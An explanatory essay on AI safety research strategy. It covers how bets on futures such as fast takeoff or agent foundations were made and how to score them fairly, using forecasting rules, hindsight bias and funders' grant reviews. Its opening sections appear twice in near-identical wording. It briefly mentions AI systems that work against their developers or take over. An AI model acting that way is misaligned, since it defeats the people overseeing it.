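# How AI safety research bets on particular futures have turned out

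## What is a bet on one scenario, and why would a safety researcher make one?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Much of it concerns systems that nobody has built yet. A researcher who wants a method to be ready in time has to guess what such a system will look like, who will build it and when. Some researchers have organised careers and whole institutes around a single guess. Since the early 2000s, people in the field have made such bets on a sudden leap to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), AI designed from a clean mathematical theory, and several other futures.

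Today's leading AI systems are built with deep learning. Developers start with a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, and a training program changes those numbers until the network's outputs fit many examples. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows, and they are hard to work out from the numbers. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of text across a very large amount of writing. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from feedback instead of examples. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards whatever earned more. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning on language models too.

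Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) illustrates the difficulty with chess. A novice has little hope of spotting a grandmaster's bad moves, though a grandmaster easily spots a novice's. People who supervise an AI more competent than themselves would be in the novice's position.

Researchers also describe possible futures in terms of timelines and takeoff. Timelines are estimates of when AI will match or exceed human experts. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes and how abrupt it is.

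Seven organisations come up again and again in this history:

- MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the oldest. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, recounted in MIRI's 2024 Mission and Strategy Update that the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003.
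- Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was the largest early funder of AI safety research.
- OpenAI, which dates from 2015, makes ChatGPT.
- Google DeepMind is Google's main AI laboratory and grew out of DeepMind, a London company that started in 2010.
- Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff started in 2021, makes the Claude models.
- ARC, the Alignment Research Center, is a small nonprofit that the researcher Paul Christiano set up in 2021 after leaving OpenAI.
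- Redwood Research, a nonprofit of the same year, runs alignment experiments and studies safeguards that should hold even if an AI works against its developers.

### Three premises

A scenario-concentrated bet is a research plan whose value depends mostly on one particular future coming about. For example, a family living near a river can afford one big improvement to their house, and they buy a pump and flood barriers instead of repairing the old roof. They are assuming that the next bad storm will bring high water rather than high wind. They also assume that the money will make the most difference in a moderate flood, since the house would survive a mild storm anyway and a burst dam would destroy it whatever they bought. Finally, they assume that someone in the family can install and run a pump. If any one of these assumptions is false, most of the money is wasted, even if the other two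 are true.

Research bets come apart in the same way. There is a premise about what the world will be like, then a leverage assumption (a belief about where, when or through whom one's own effort makes the most difference), and finally a premise about ability, meaning whether this team can do the work. Written as a rough formula:

value of a plan = sum, over all possible futures, of p × L × a

Here p is the probability of a future, L is how much competent work would help in that future, and a is how much of that work the team can deliver. A plan is a scenario-concentrated bet when one future supplies most of the sum. That future doesn't have to be the most likely one. If a is 1 in both cases, a future with a 20% chance and an L of 10 contributes 2, while a future with an 80% chance and an L of 1 contributes 0.8.

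Researchers divide this formula in different ways. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor keep probability separate and use "leverage" for everything else, meaning a strategy's expected impact if the scenario happens. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano splits L into two factors that are multiplied together, the share of the expected future that humanity loses by failing at alignment and how far extra effort would change that share.

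For example, a team of experienced AI safety researchers in early 2026 might plan for AI research to be fully automated by the end of 2027. They would write detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques and drop outreach to students, who would barely have graduated by then. Their premise about the world is that the date is right. Their leverage assumption is that effort counts for more if automation comes that soon, because governments and other institutions will have had little time to act. Their premise about ability is that they know the field and can start at once.

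Researchers who bet on an early date for automation could be right about the date and still overestimate their leverage. Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more if automation came around 2035 instead of 2027, partly because a very rapid transition makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. If so, a team that could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would have to cut it by up to one and a half points in the 2027 world to do as much good. Forethought offers these rough figures for discussion.

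Some plans depend less on a single scenario. In *What timelines to act on* (2026), Oscar Delaney thinks that policy work with the US government matters on nearly all timelines, while work inside AI companies can matter on very short ones and building up the safety community suits longer ones.

### Reasons to concentrate

The most common argument for concentrating research is that effort may change nothing in worlds that are safe anyway or lost anyway. The family by the river reasoned similarly when they ignored both the mild storm and the burst dam. MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote in 2017, illustrates the hopeless case with numbers. A security expert hears about a start-up that plans to launch trading drones under a chief executive with no feel for security. The expert guesses that the odds against a secure product are a million to one.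 Patient advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to one, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. If a project had a 15% chance, it could make sense to look for ways to raise it to 30% or 80%.

The reasoning rests on the logistic curve, an S-shaped line that turns odds into probabilities. It is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. If hard work multiplies the odds of success by five wherever a project starts, the gain in probability looks like this:

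| Chance before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 3.8 |
| 15% | 47% | 32 |
| 50% | 83% | 33 |
| 99% | 99.8% | 0.8 |

So researchers who are unsure how hard alignment is have some reason to work as if it were moderately hard. Anthropic reasons much like this, describing three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can solve the problem and the right course is not to build very advanced AI at all. Anthropic expects safety research to have its greatest effect in the intermediate scenario, but it presents its programme as a portfolio and says it will not bet on a single scenario. If the pessimistic scenario is true, it can use the failure of its techniques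 as evidence to raise the alarm. I would call this a partial hedge, since the assumption that research matters most in the intermediate scenario still guides the work.

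## What is a bet on one scenario, and why would a safety researcher make one?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Much of it concerns systems that nobody has built yet. To have a method ready in time, researchers have to guess what such a system will look like, who will build it and when. Some have organised careers and whole institutes around a single guess. Since the early 2000s, people in the field have bet in this way on a sudden leap to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), on AI designed from a clean mathematical theory, and on several other futures.

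Today's leading AI systems come from deep learning. Developers start with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, and a training program repeatedly nudges those numbers until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows, and they are hard to work out by looking at the numbers. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards whatever earned more. Developers now routinely apply this to language models.

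Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) illustrates the difficulty by comparing people who supervise an AI more competent than themselves to a chess novice, who has little hope of spotting a grandmaster's bad moves even though a grandmaster easily spots a novice's.

Timelines are estimates of when AI will match or exceed human experts. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI. Researchers call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes and how abrupt it is.

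Seven organisations come up again and again in this history:

- MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the oldest. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, recounted in MIRI's 2024 Mission and Strategy Update that the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003.
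- Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was the largest early funder of AI safety research.
- OpenAI, which dates from 2015, makes ChatGPT.
- Google DeepMind is Google's main AI laboratory and grew out of DeepMind, a London company that started in 2010.
- Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff started in 2021, makes the Claude models.
- ARC, the Alignment Research Center, is a small nonprofit that the researcher Paul Christiano set up in 2021 after leaving OpenAI.
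- Redwood Research, a nonprofit of the same year, runs alignment experiments and studies safeguards that should hold even if an AI works against its developers.

### Three premises

A scenario-concentrated bet is a research plan whose value depends mostly on one particular future coming about. A household near a river makes a similar bet if it can afford only one big improvement and buys a pump and flood barriers instead of fixing the old roof. The family is assuming that the next bad storm will bring high water rather than high wind. They are also assuming that the money matters most in a moderate flood, because the house would survive a mild storm anyway and a burst dam would destroy it regardless. Finally, they are assuming that someone in the family can install and run a pump. Any one of these assumptions can be false while the other two are true, and that would be enough to waste most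 of the money.

Research bets come apart in the same way. There is a premise about what the world will be like, then a leverage assumption (a belief about where, when or through whom one's own effort makes the most difference), and finally a premise about ability, meaning whether this team can do the work. As a rough formula:

value of a plan = sum, over all possible futures, of p × L × a

The expected good from a plan is the sum of p × L × a over possible futures, where p is the probability of a future, L is how much good competent work would do in it, and a is how much of that work the team can deliver. A plan is a scenario-concentrated bet when one future supplies most of the sum. That future doesn't have to be the most likely one. If a is 1 in both cases, a future with a 20% chance and an L of 10 contributes 2, while one with an 80% chance and an L of 1 contributes 0.8.

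Others divide the formula differently. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor keep probability separate and use "leverage" for everything else, meaning a strategy's expected impact if the scenario happens. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano treats L as the product of two factors, the share of the expected future that humanity loses by failing at alignment and how much extra effort would change that share.

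For example, a team of experienced AI safety researchers in early 2026 might plan for a world in which AI does all AI research without human help by the end of 2027. They would write detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques and drop outreach to students, who would barely have graduated by then. Their premise about the world is the 2027 date. Their leverage assumption is that effort counts for more in a 2027 world, where governments and other institutions will have had little time to act. Their premise about ability is that they know the field and can start at once.

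A bet's forecast could come true and its assumption about leverage could still be wrong. Forethought roughly estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if full automation came around 2035 instead of 2027, mainly because the earlier date makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. If that is right, a team that could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would have to cut it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 world to do as much good.

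Plenty of safety work depends less on a single scenario. In *What timelines to act on* (2026), Oscar Delaney thinks that policy work with the US government matters on nearly all timelines, while work inside AI companies can matter on very short ones and building up the safety community suits longer ones.

### Reasons to concentrate

The most common argument for concentrating research on one scenario is that effort may change nothing in worlds that are safe anyway or lost anyway, just as the family by the river ignored both the mild storm and the burst dam. MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue that Yudkowsky wrote in 2017, gives a numerical example of a hopeless case. A security expert hears about a start-up that plans to launch trading drones under a chief executive with no feel for security. The expert guesses that the odds against a secure product are a million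 to one. Patient advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to one, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. If the project started with a 15% chance, it could make a lot of sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%.

The reasoning rests on the logistic curve, an S-shaped line that turns odds into probabilities. It is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. If hard work multiplies the odds of success by five wherever a project starts, the gain in probability looks like this:

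| Chance before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 3.8 |
| 15% | 47% | 32 |
| 50% | 83% | 33 |
| 99% | 99.8% | 0.8 |

A researcher who is unsure how hard alignment is therefore has some reason to work as if it were moderately hard. Anthropic reasons much like this. It describes an optimistic scenario, in which existing techniques are already largely sufficient; an intermediate one, in which catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it; and a pessimistic one, in which the problem is essentially unsolvable and very advanced AI should not be built. Anthropic expects safety research to have its greatest effect in the intermediate scenario, but it prefers a portfolio to a bet on any single scenario, because if the pessimistic one is true, failed techniques would provide evidence for raising the alarm.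 The portfolio is a hedge, though it is still guided by an assumption about where research can make the most difference.

The argument only helps someone who knows roughly where humanity is on the curve, and people disagree about that. By 2022 Yudkowsky put it near the bottom. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied in *Success without dignity* (2023) that humanity is on the part of the curve where extra effort is most valuable. Delaney shows that someone who thinks catastrophe very likely may conclude that the surviving worlds are mostly ones where AI arrives late, and so focus on long timelines. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely may focus on short timelines instead, having concluded that most of the remaining danger is in worlds where AI arrives unusually early.

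A researcher might also bet on a scenario because few others are preparing for it, so each person who does adds more. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* (2020), suggested that safety work may be more neglected if timelines are short, and that this might justify acting as if they were. Kokotajlo was unsure and asked readers for considerations on either side. A consideration on the other side is that the field may grow, so a longer wait would leave more people with more money to do the work. Forethought puts the past annual growth of the effective altruism community, a major source of the field's people and money, at 10–25%. Eight more years at those rates would multiply the community's resources by between two and six.

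People may also bet on one scenario because it suits their skills or position. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers plausibly have their greatest effect on takeover risk if timelines are short, because they can do useful work immediately, while funders have theirs if timelines are medium, because large sums take time to spend well. Delaney goes further and advises staff at the leading AI companies to plan for different timelines from secondary-school pupils, even if both groups hold the same beliefs about the dates. This kind of specialisation lets a community cover many futures even though each member covers only one.

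### Playing to your outs

Researchers who think the odds are very bad sometimes borrow an idea from card games. An out is a card or event that would let a losing player win, and playing to your outs means acting as if it will come. The player Reid Duke gives an example in *Playing Ahead, Playing Behind* (2015), a Wizards of the Coast column on the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player is losing, and the only card that can help is one that destroys every creature on the table. The player can play normally or prepare for the card, for instance by keeping a creature in hand, where it is safe. If the card stays in the deck, the player loses either way. If it turns up, the player will probably win after preparing and probably lose otherwise. Duke recommends preparing however unlikely the card is, because it doesn't hurt the player's chances.

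The case for preparing depends on the claim that all the other branches are lost. Suppose the card comes 10% of the time, and preparing for it raises the chance of winning in that case from 30% to 70%. That adds four percentage points to the overall chance of winning. But suppose the player has overlooked something, and normal play would also win 5% of the time when the card does not come. Preparing gives up that chance, which subtracts four and a half points, so it is now worse than normal play.

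Yudkowsky attacked a careless version of this reasoning on 1 April 2022, in a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". Despite the date, most of the post was serious. Yudkowsky thought humanity very unlikely to survive the arrival of advanced AI and proposed judging work by how much it raises the log odds of survival. By that measure, a fivefold improvement in the odds counts the same whether the odds start out very low or near even. The post then addresses the temptation to act as if a scheme will work because everyone dies if it doesn't.

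Yudkowsky's main answer was that people do not stop at one convenient assumption. When they meet another unpleasant fact, they decide they are doomed if it is true and assume it away too. A plan that relies on one assumption with a 30% chance of being true covers 30% of the possible worlds. With three independent assumptions of that kind it covers 2.7%, and with five about 0.2%. Yudkowsky wrote that if such reasoning were ever sound, it would justify exactly one improbable assumption, and that people who reason this way rarely keep count. He also wrote that schemes in an unfamiliar and hostile domain work far less often than they seem to on paper, and that desperate ones often do harm.

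Yudkowsky also claimed that the worlds that survive will mostly be ones where people kept working on the situation as they believed it to be, so they could use a lucky surprise from a source nobody had bet on. The arithmetic doesn't depend on this claim, which is a judgement about how breakthroughs happen.

Jeffrey Ladish replied within weeks in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). Ladish accepted the strategy but found the slogan demoralising, and took the card player's phrase from a conversation with Eli Rose and Seraphina Nix. Ladish answered the worry about convenient assumptions by arguing that any workable plan will probably need several things to go right. It is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others look unlikely to come together in time, but not to treat the nearest available scheme as an out because no real one is in sight.

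The distinction is useful, but commenters under Ladish's post pointed out that it is hard to apply. Unlike a Magic player, who can often list the cards that would save the game, a researcher cannot list the events that would save the world. The researcher may also mistake a dead end for an out, and may damage outs that nobody has noticed. Another commenter doubted that the advice works for a group, because a hundred people without shared leadership, each playing to a different out, could easily work against each other.

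### The main bets since 2000

- From the early 2000s: fast takeoff. Researchers planned for an abrupt jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, with little chance to correct mistakes on the way.
- From the 2000s onwards: arrival dates. People chose projects, careers and spending schedules by when they expected advanced AI.
- From 2013: agent foundations, MIRI's mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner embedded in the world should form beliefs and make decisions.
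- From the mid-2010s: safety methods for agents that reinforcement learning trains to maximise a reward.
- From 2016: prosaic alignment, the attempt to align AI that developers build with existing deep learning methods, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence.
- 2017–2020: MIRI's second research programme, which relied much more on engineering.
- From about 2020: ambitious technical programmes, among them mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings.
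- From 2023: MIRI's turn to policy, in the hope that governments will agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.
- From 2023, on a large scale: plans to buy time and let AI systems do much of the alignment research. OpenAI set up a team for this purpose in July of that year.

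## How can a research bet be scored fairly?

A reviewer in December 2026 knows things that the people who made these bets did not, such as that the most capable AI systems came out of deep learning. In the early 2000s, deep learning was one possibility among several. Hindsight makes it easy to mark every bet on another approach as a mistake.

A fair review needs two separate scores. The ex ante score is a judgement of a bet by what its makers could reasonably have known when they made it. The ex post score is a judgement of the same bet by what happened afterwards. The family by the river, which can afford either flood barriers or a new roof, shows how the two can come apart. Suppose it buys the barriers:

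| | The river floods | The wind takes the roof |
|---|---|---|
| The family had good reason to expect a flood | Good decision, good result | Good decision, bad result |
| The family ignored a map that put the house far above any likely water | Bad decision, good result | Bad decision, bad result |

Neighbours who see only the outcome will probably admire a family that ignored the hazard map and got lucky, and pity or scold one that read the map properly and still lost its roof.

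### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Psychologists have tested how well people keep the two scores apart. For *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a short passage about a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. According to the passage, there were only about 12,000 Gurkhas, but they fought bravely and the mountains suited them. One group estimated the chances of four possible endings. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence saying how the war ended. Each of these groups was told a different ending, so three of the four were false. On average, students who were told no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%.

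Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using four events. The reported ending looked more likely every time, by 10.8 percentage points on average. People now call this hindsight bias. The ending students heard also affected which facts they thought mattered. Those who had heard of a British victory gave more weight to the detail that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Someone who reads an old AI safety document today is in a similar position, because the remarks about neural networks will stand out.

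Telling people to ignore the ending made little difference. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they had not heard it, they still rated the reported ending 9.2 points more likely. In a related study, people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and months later tried to recall their predictions. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. This is a good reason to prefer what a researcher wrote at the time to what they remember now.

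Hindsight bias is well known, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found a moderate average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's own experiments. One succeeded, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60, and two failed. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues tested 431 people in Brazil and found an average effect of only 0.12. Hindsight bias is probably real, but a reviewer shouldn't assume that it explains every harsh verdict on an old bet.

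Even a judge who knows the exact odds can think worse of a decision because it turned out badly, which is called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told 20 students about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the risk of death was 8% in both versions.

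*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found a larger effect, about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations. Some of the increase may be due to the change in design. The original students saw both versions of each case and often remembered their earlier answer, so they could answer consistently, which the new participants could not do. The bias appeared even among people who said outcomes should not count.

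Still, results are sometimes fair evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge who doesn't know what the decision maker knew can reasonably take a disaster as a hint of carelessness. Results from a run of similar decisions also help show what the odds were. Both points apply to AI safety research, where much of the early reasoning was never written down and the same few people and funders made many bets. If the reasons for a decision are well documented, one failure adds little to what we know about its quality. We can learn much more from a string of failures by people who expected to succeed.

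### What a bet was worth at the time

The ex ante value of a research bet is roughly:

ex ante value = P(world) × P(research succeeds in that world) × P(builders use the result) × benefit − cost

P(world) is the probability that the future in question comes about. The builders are whoever develops the AI, and they may ignore a safety method that is slow, expensive or unfamiliar. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have gone well. The benefit is the improvement over the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had nobody done the work. This formula splits the earlier one, p × L × a, into more factors. P(world) is p, the chance of success is a, and the product of the last two factors is L.

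A hypothetical research programme bets on a future that has a 30% chance of coming about. If that future arrives, the research has a 20% chance of succeeding, and if it succeeds, builders have a 50% chance of using it. The chance of all three is 3%. If the programme would then cut the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points, its expected benefit, before costs, is a reduction of 0.15 points. A more conventional project might have a 36% chance of working but cut the risk by only 0.2 points, for an expected reduction of about 0.07. If the two cost the same, the first programme is the better choice, even though it has a 97% chance of failing.

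That conclusion depends heavily on P(world). If a careful person had given the programme's future a 10% chance instead of 30%, the programme's value would have dropped to 0.05 points, below the conventional project's. So the ex ante score depends largely on what evidence about the future was available and whether the researchers took it seriously.

A bet with a positive value was still a poor decision if the same people had a clearly better option at the time. The formula also leaves out salvage value, the part of an abandoned programme (people, ideas, tools) that remains useful in some other future. A reviewer has to add that separately, and should be a little suspicious of it, because people who have just lost a bet have a motive to find some.

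### Grading a forecast

A numerical forecast is easier to grade than a plan. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published estimates for agent foundations, MIRI's mathematical programme. Open Philanthropy had reviewed several of MIRI's papers about a year earlier. Dewey estimated that if people did relatively little other alignment research, a mature version of the programme would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI around the time when advanced AI first became possible.

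Dewey lowered the estimate from 20% to about 10% to account for what other research might achieve without MIRI's programme, and treated the lower number as the one that mattered for funding. Dewey had most hope for training AI to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval, and thought that if this worked, MIRI's programme would have little left to add.

Dewey doubted MIRI's programme partly because it aimed for a complete mathematical description of good reasoning, and Dewey had found no case in which such a description had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. The work had also won few strong advocates among AI researchers. But Dewey respected the judgement of MIRI's staff, who were far more optimistic, and thought it would be wrong to give their view a weight as low as 1%.

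We can compare Dewey's answer with that of a hypothetical supporter of the programme who answered the same question with 50%. There are two common ways to score their answers.

The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast is (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores. Lower is better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25.

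The logarithmic score is log₂(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is measured in bits. The best possible score is 0, for certainty in the right answer, and all other scores are negative.

| | Dewey (10%) | Invented supporter (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if the answer is no | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Brier score if the answer is yes | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic score if no | −0.15 | −1.00 |
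| Logarithmic score if yes | −3.32 | −1.00 |

If the answer is no, Dewey wins by about 0.85 bits, having given the right answer a probability of 90% where the supporter gave it 50%, a ratio of 1.8. Someone who had trusted the two equally should then favour Dewey by 1.8 to 1, or about 64%, which is a smaller advantage than the Brier column may suggest. If the answer is yes, Dewey loses by 2.3 bits, a ratio of five to one for the supporter.

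Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Someone who believes 10% and says so expects a Brier score of 0.09, while rounding down to 0% for effect would raise it to 0.10. The logarithmic rule punishes false certainty much more heavily, with an infinite penalty for saying 0% about something that then happens. This difference matters for long shots, because if an unlikely event happens, forecasters who said 1% and 0.1% get almost the same Brier score but logarithmic scores more than three bits apart.

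Dewey's estimate also applied only to a mature version of the programme. If the work stops before it matures, a strict scorer has to declare the forecast void. The comparison in the table shows what a negative answer would mean and is not a final result.

Even a clear negative answer wouldn't prove that funding MIRI was wrong. At 10%, Dewey still wanted to support at least some of the work. Other funders were unlikely to pay for it, so Open Philanthropy's money would have made a real difference if the work turned out to matter. Continuing the work would also produce more evidence about whether it could ever apply to advanced AI. A funder making five independent bets, each with a 10% chance of success, will see all five fail 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). It takes 22 such bets to have a 90% chance of at least one success.

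Repeated failure eventually counts against a forecaster. Five independent bets would all fail only 3% of the time if each had a 50% chance of success, but 59% of the time if each had a 10% chance. Five straight failures therefore favour the 10% estimate by about 19 to 1, while a single failure favours it by less than 2 to 1.

This arithmetic assumes the bets are independent, but AI safety bets often share a premise. Suppose five programmes can succeed only in a future that has a 20% chance of happening, and each would have a 50% chance of success in it. Each programme still has a 10% chance overall, but now all five fail 81% of the time. A funder who backs several teams whose work assumes the same future is therefore much less diversified than one who makes the same number of independent bets.

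### Where the scoring gets difficult

The students who judged the heart operation knew the odds. Nobody knows what the chance was, as of 2005, that AI would leap to superintelligence in a few days, because history happens only once. Fischhoff's example is nuclear war in the 1960s. Someone could have put the chance at 7% or at 98.6%, and the fact that no war occurred rules out only an estimate of 100%. An ex ante score for a unique event therefore depends on how reviewers judge the evidence, and two fair-minded reviewers may disagree.

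Vague premises also make bets harder to score. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for lessons in old forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found that many were too imprecise to judge. AI safety researchers rarely wrote down a date by which their premise should have come true, or what they would expect to see before then if it was right. Christiano and Yudkowsky are an exception, because they agreed on odds and a deadline for a bet about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Without a deadline, a person who expects a sudden leap can always say that it is still to come, and may be correct. Several bets in this history are still open for this reason, so a reviewer can score the decisions and any interim predictions, but not the final outcome.

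Disputes about the counterfactual can be even harder to settle. *What just happened?*, a critical history of alignment research by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, gives the example of some safety researchers' defense of speeding up AI. They argued that this would make later progress slower by using up an overhang, which is unused potential, such as spare computing power, that could make later progress abrupt. If later progress turns out to be fast, they can reply that it would otherwise have been faster still. The essay calls the argument unfalsifiable because a defender can always construct a worse alternative history. It also argues that there are so many possible futures that people can find one in which their preferred work looks valuable. This is a fair warning, but critics can choose a convenient counterfactual as easily as defenders can.

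The same essay rightly judges Christiano's forecasts and strategy separately. It credits Christiano with being right that takeoff would be much slower than Yudkowsky had predicted and that AI could advance without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. But it criticises Christiano's decision to work at OpenAI, partly because others took the success of the forecasts as support for the company's overall strategy.

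Most people who know enough to judge these bets have made bets of their own. The essay's author is enthusiastic about using agent foundations to align neural networks, so has a stake in how people remember the work that displaced it. Dewey, who was sceptical of agent foundations, worked for a funder that supported competing approaches. Either could still be right, but their stakes are a reason to look for points that judges concede against their own side, and for verdicts on which rivals agree.

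### How funders have checked their own bets

Open Philanthropy began experimenting with numerical predictions in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. Staff who recommend a grant can attach forecasts to it, which they later mark true or false. Javier Prieto (2022) reported in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* that staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 743 had come due and been marked true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217, somewhat better than the 0.25 that anyone would get by always answering 50%. Untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, scored 0.21.

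A Brier score mixes two abilities. Calibration means that events to which a person gives 70% happen about 70% of the time. Resolution means telling likely events from unlikely ones, which somebody who always says 50% cannot do even with perfect calibration. Open Philanthropy's score breaks down as follows:

0.217 = 0.250 (the difficulty of the questions) + 0.004 (miscalibration) − 0.037 (resolution)

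So its staff judged their own uncertainty fairly well, but they weren't very good at predicting which outcomes would happen. Prieto thinks this may be because they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes. They looked overconfident when they gave events a chance above 90%, since those events happened only slightly more than half the time. But only eight scored predictions fell in that range, so this is weak evidence.

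The grant investigators usually scored their own predictions, and the scored ones weren't a random sample. The subjects of the predictions are a more serious limit here. Only 13% looked four or more years ahead, and Prieto's examples include whether a grantee would hire staff on schedule and whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant. A funder can predict all of these well and still be backing research for a future that doesn't happen. The charity evaluator GiveWell's review of its forecasts from 2021 to 2023 was also based on a partial record, since only 198 of the 660 had results.

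The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 and gave many small grants to AI safety projects, got its best-known check from an outsider. Nuño Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, searched for public traces of 23 grants at least two years after the fund had made them:

| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
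| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven grants met or beat expectations, and the outcomes of six are unknown. The share of good results would be 48% if all six failed and 74% if all six succeeded. Those six also received over a third of the money. Sempere had excluded five other grants because of possible conflicts of interest, and found that some grantees with no visible results had produced unpublished work.

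A grant counted as a success here if the project did roughly what it was funded to do. One success was a $39,000 grant for Robert Miles's videos about AI alignment, whose average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere noted that the important question was whether the videos lead to more researchers or donors or some wider change, and that this was still open.

Sempere thought the mixed results might mean that the fund was taking about the right amount of risk for hits-based giving, in which a few large successes are supposed to make up for many failures. One could equally conclude that a fund looking for rare successes should fail more often than this one did. The table doesn't show which interpretation is right, because it counts grants without measuring their effects, and a single grant could have produced nearly all the value.

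A later dispute concerned $100,000 that the fund gave Lone Pine Games in July 2022 for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI that will let people switch it off. Almost two years later, *Review of past grants*, a complaint on a forum for effective altruists, reported that there was no trace of the game. The grant's main evaluator at the fund agreed that it was bad in retrospect, but defended making risky grants of this type, since most early-stage ventures fail.

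The evaluator also gave a reason that belongs in the ex ante score. In mid-2022 money was so plentiful that good projects were hard to find, so the best alternative use of $100,000 was worth less than it would be later. Another reply from the fund's side contained a criticism that would have been reasonable even if the game had become a hit. The fund had paid out the grant without tying the money to progress, and staged payments might have been better.

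Funders make a weaker case when they look only at their successes. Manifund lets selected experts give away money for AI safety, and its *Regranting in 2026* argues that a few successes can prove the programme's value. Its example is $143,000 that helped to start the research group Timaeus in 2023. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. One such grant could make up for many failures, but a reader also needs to know how much the whole programme spent and who else might have funded Timaeus. The later money shows that another funder thinks highly of the group, which is weaker evidence than a result that makes AI safer.

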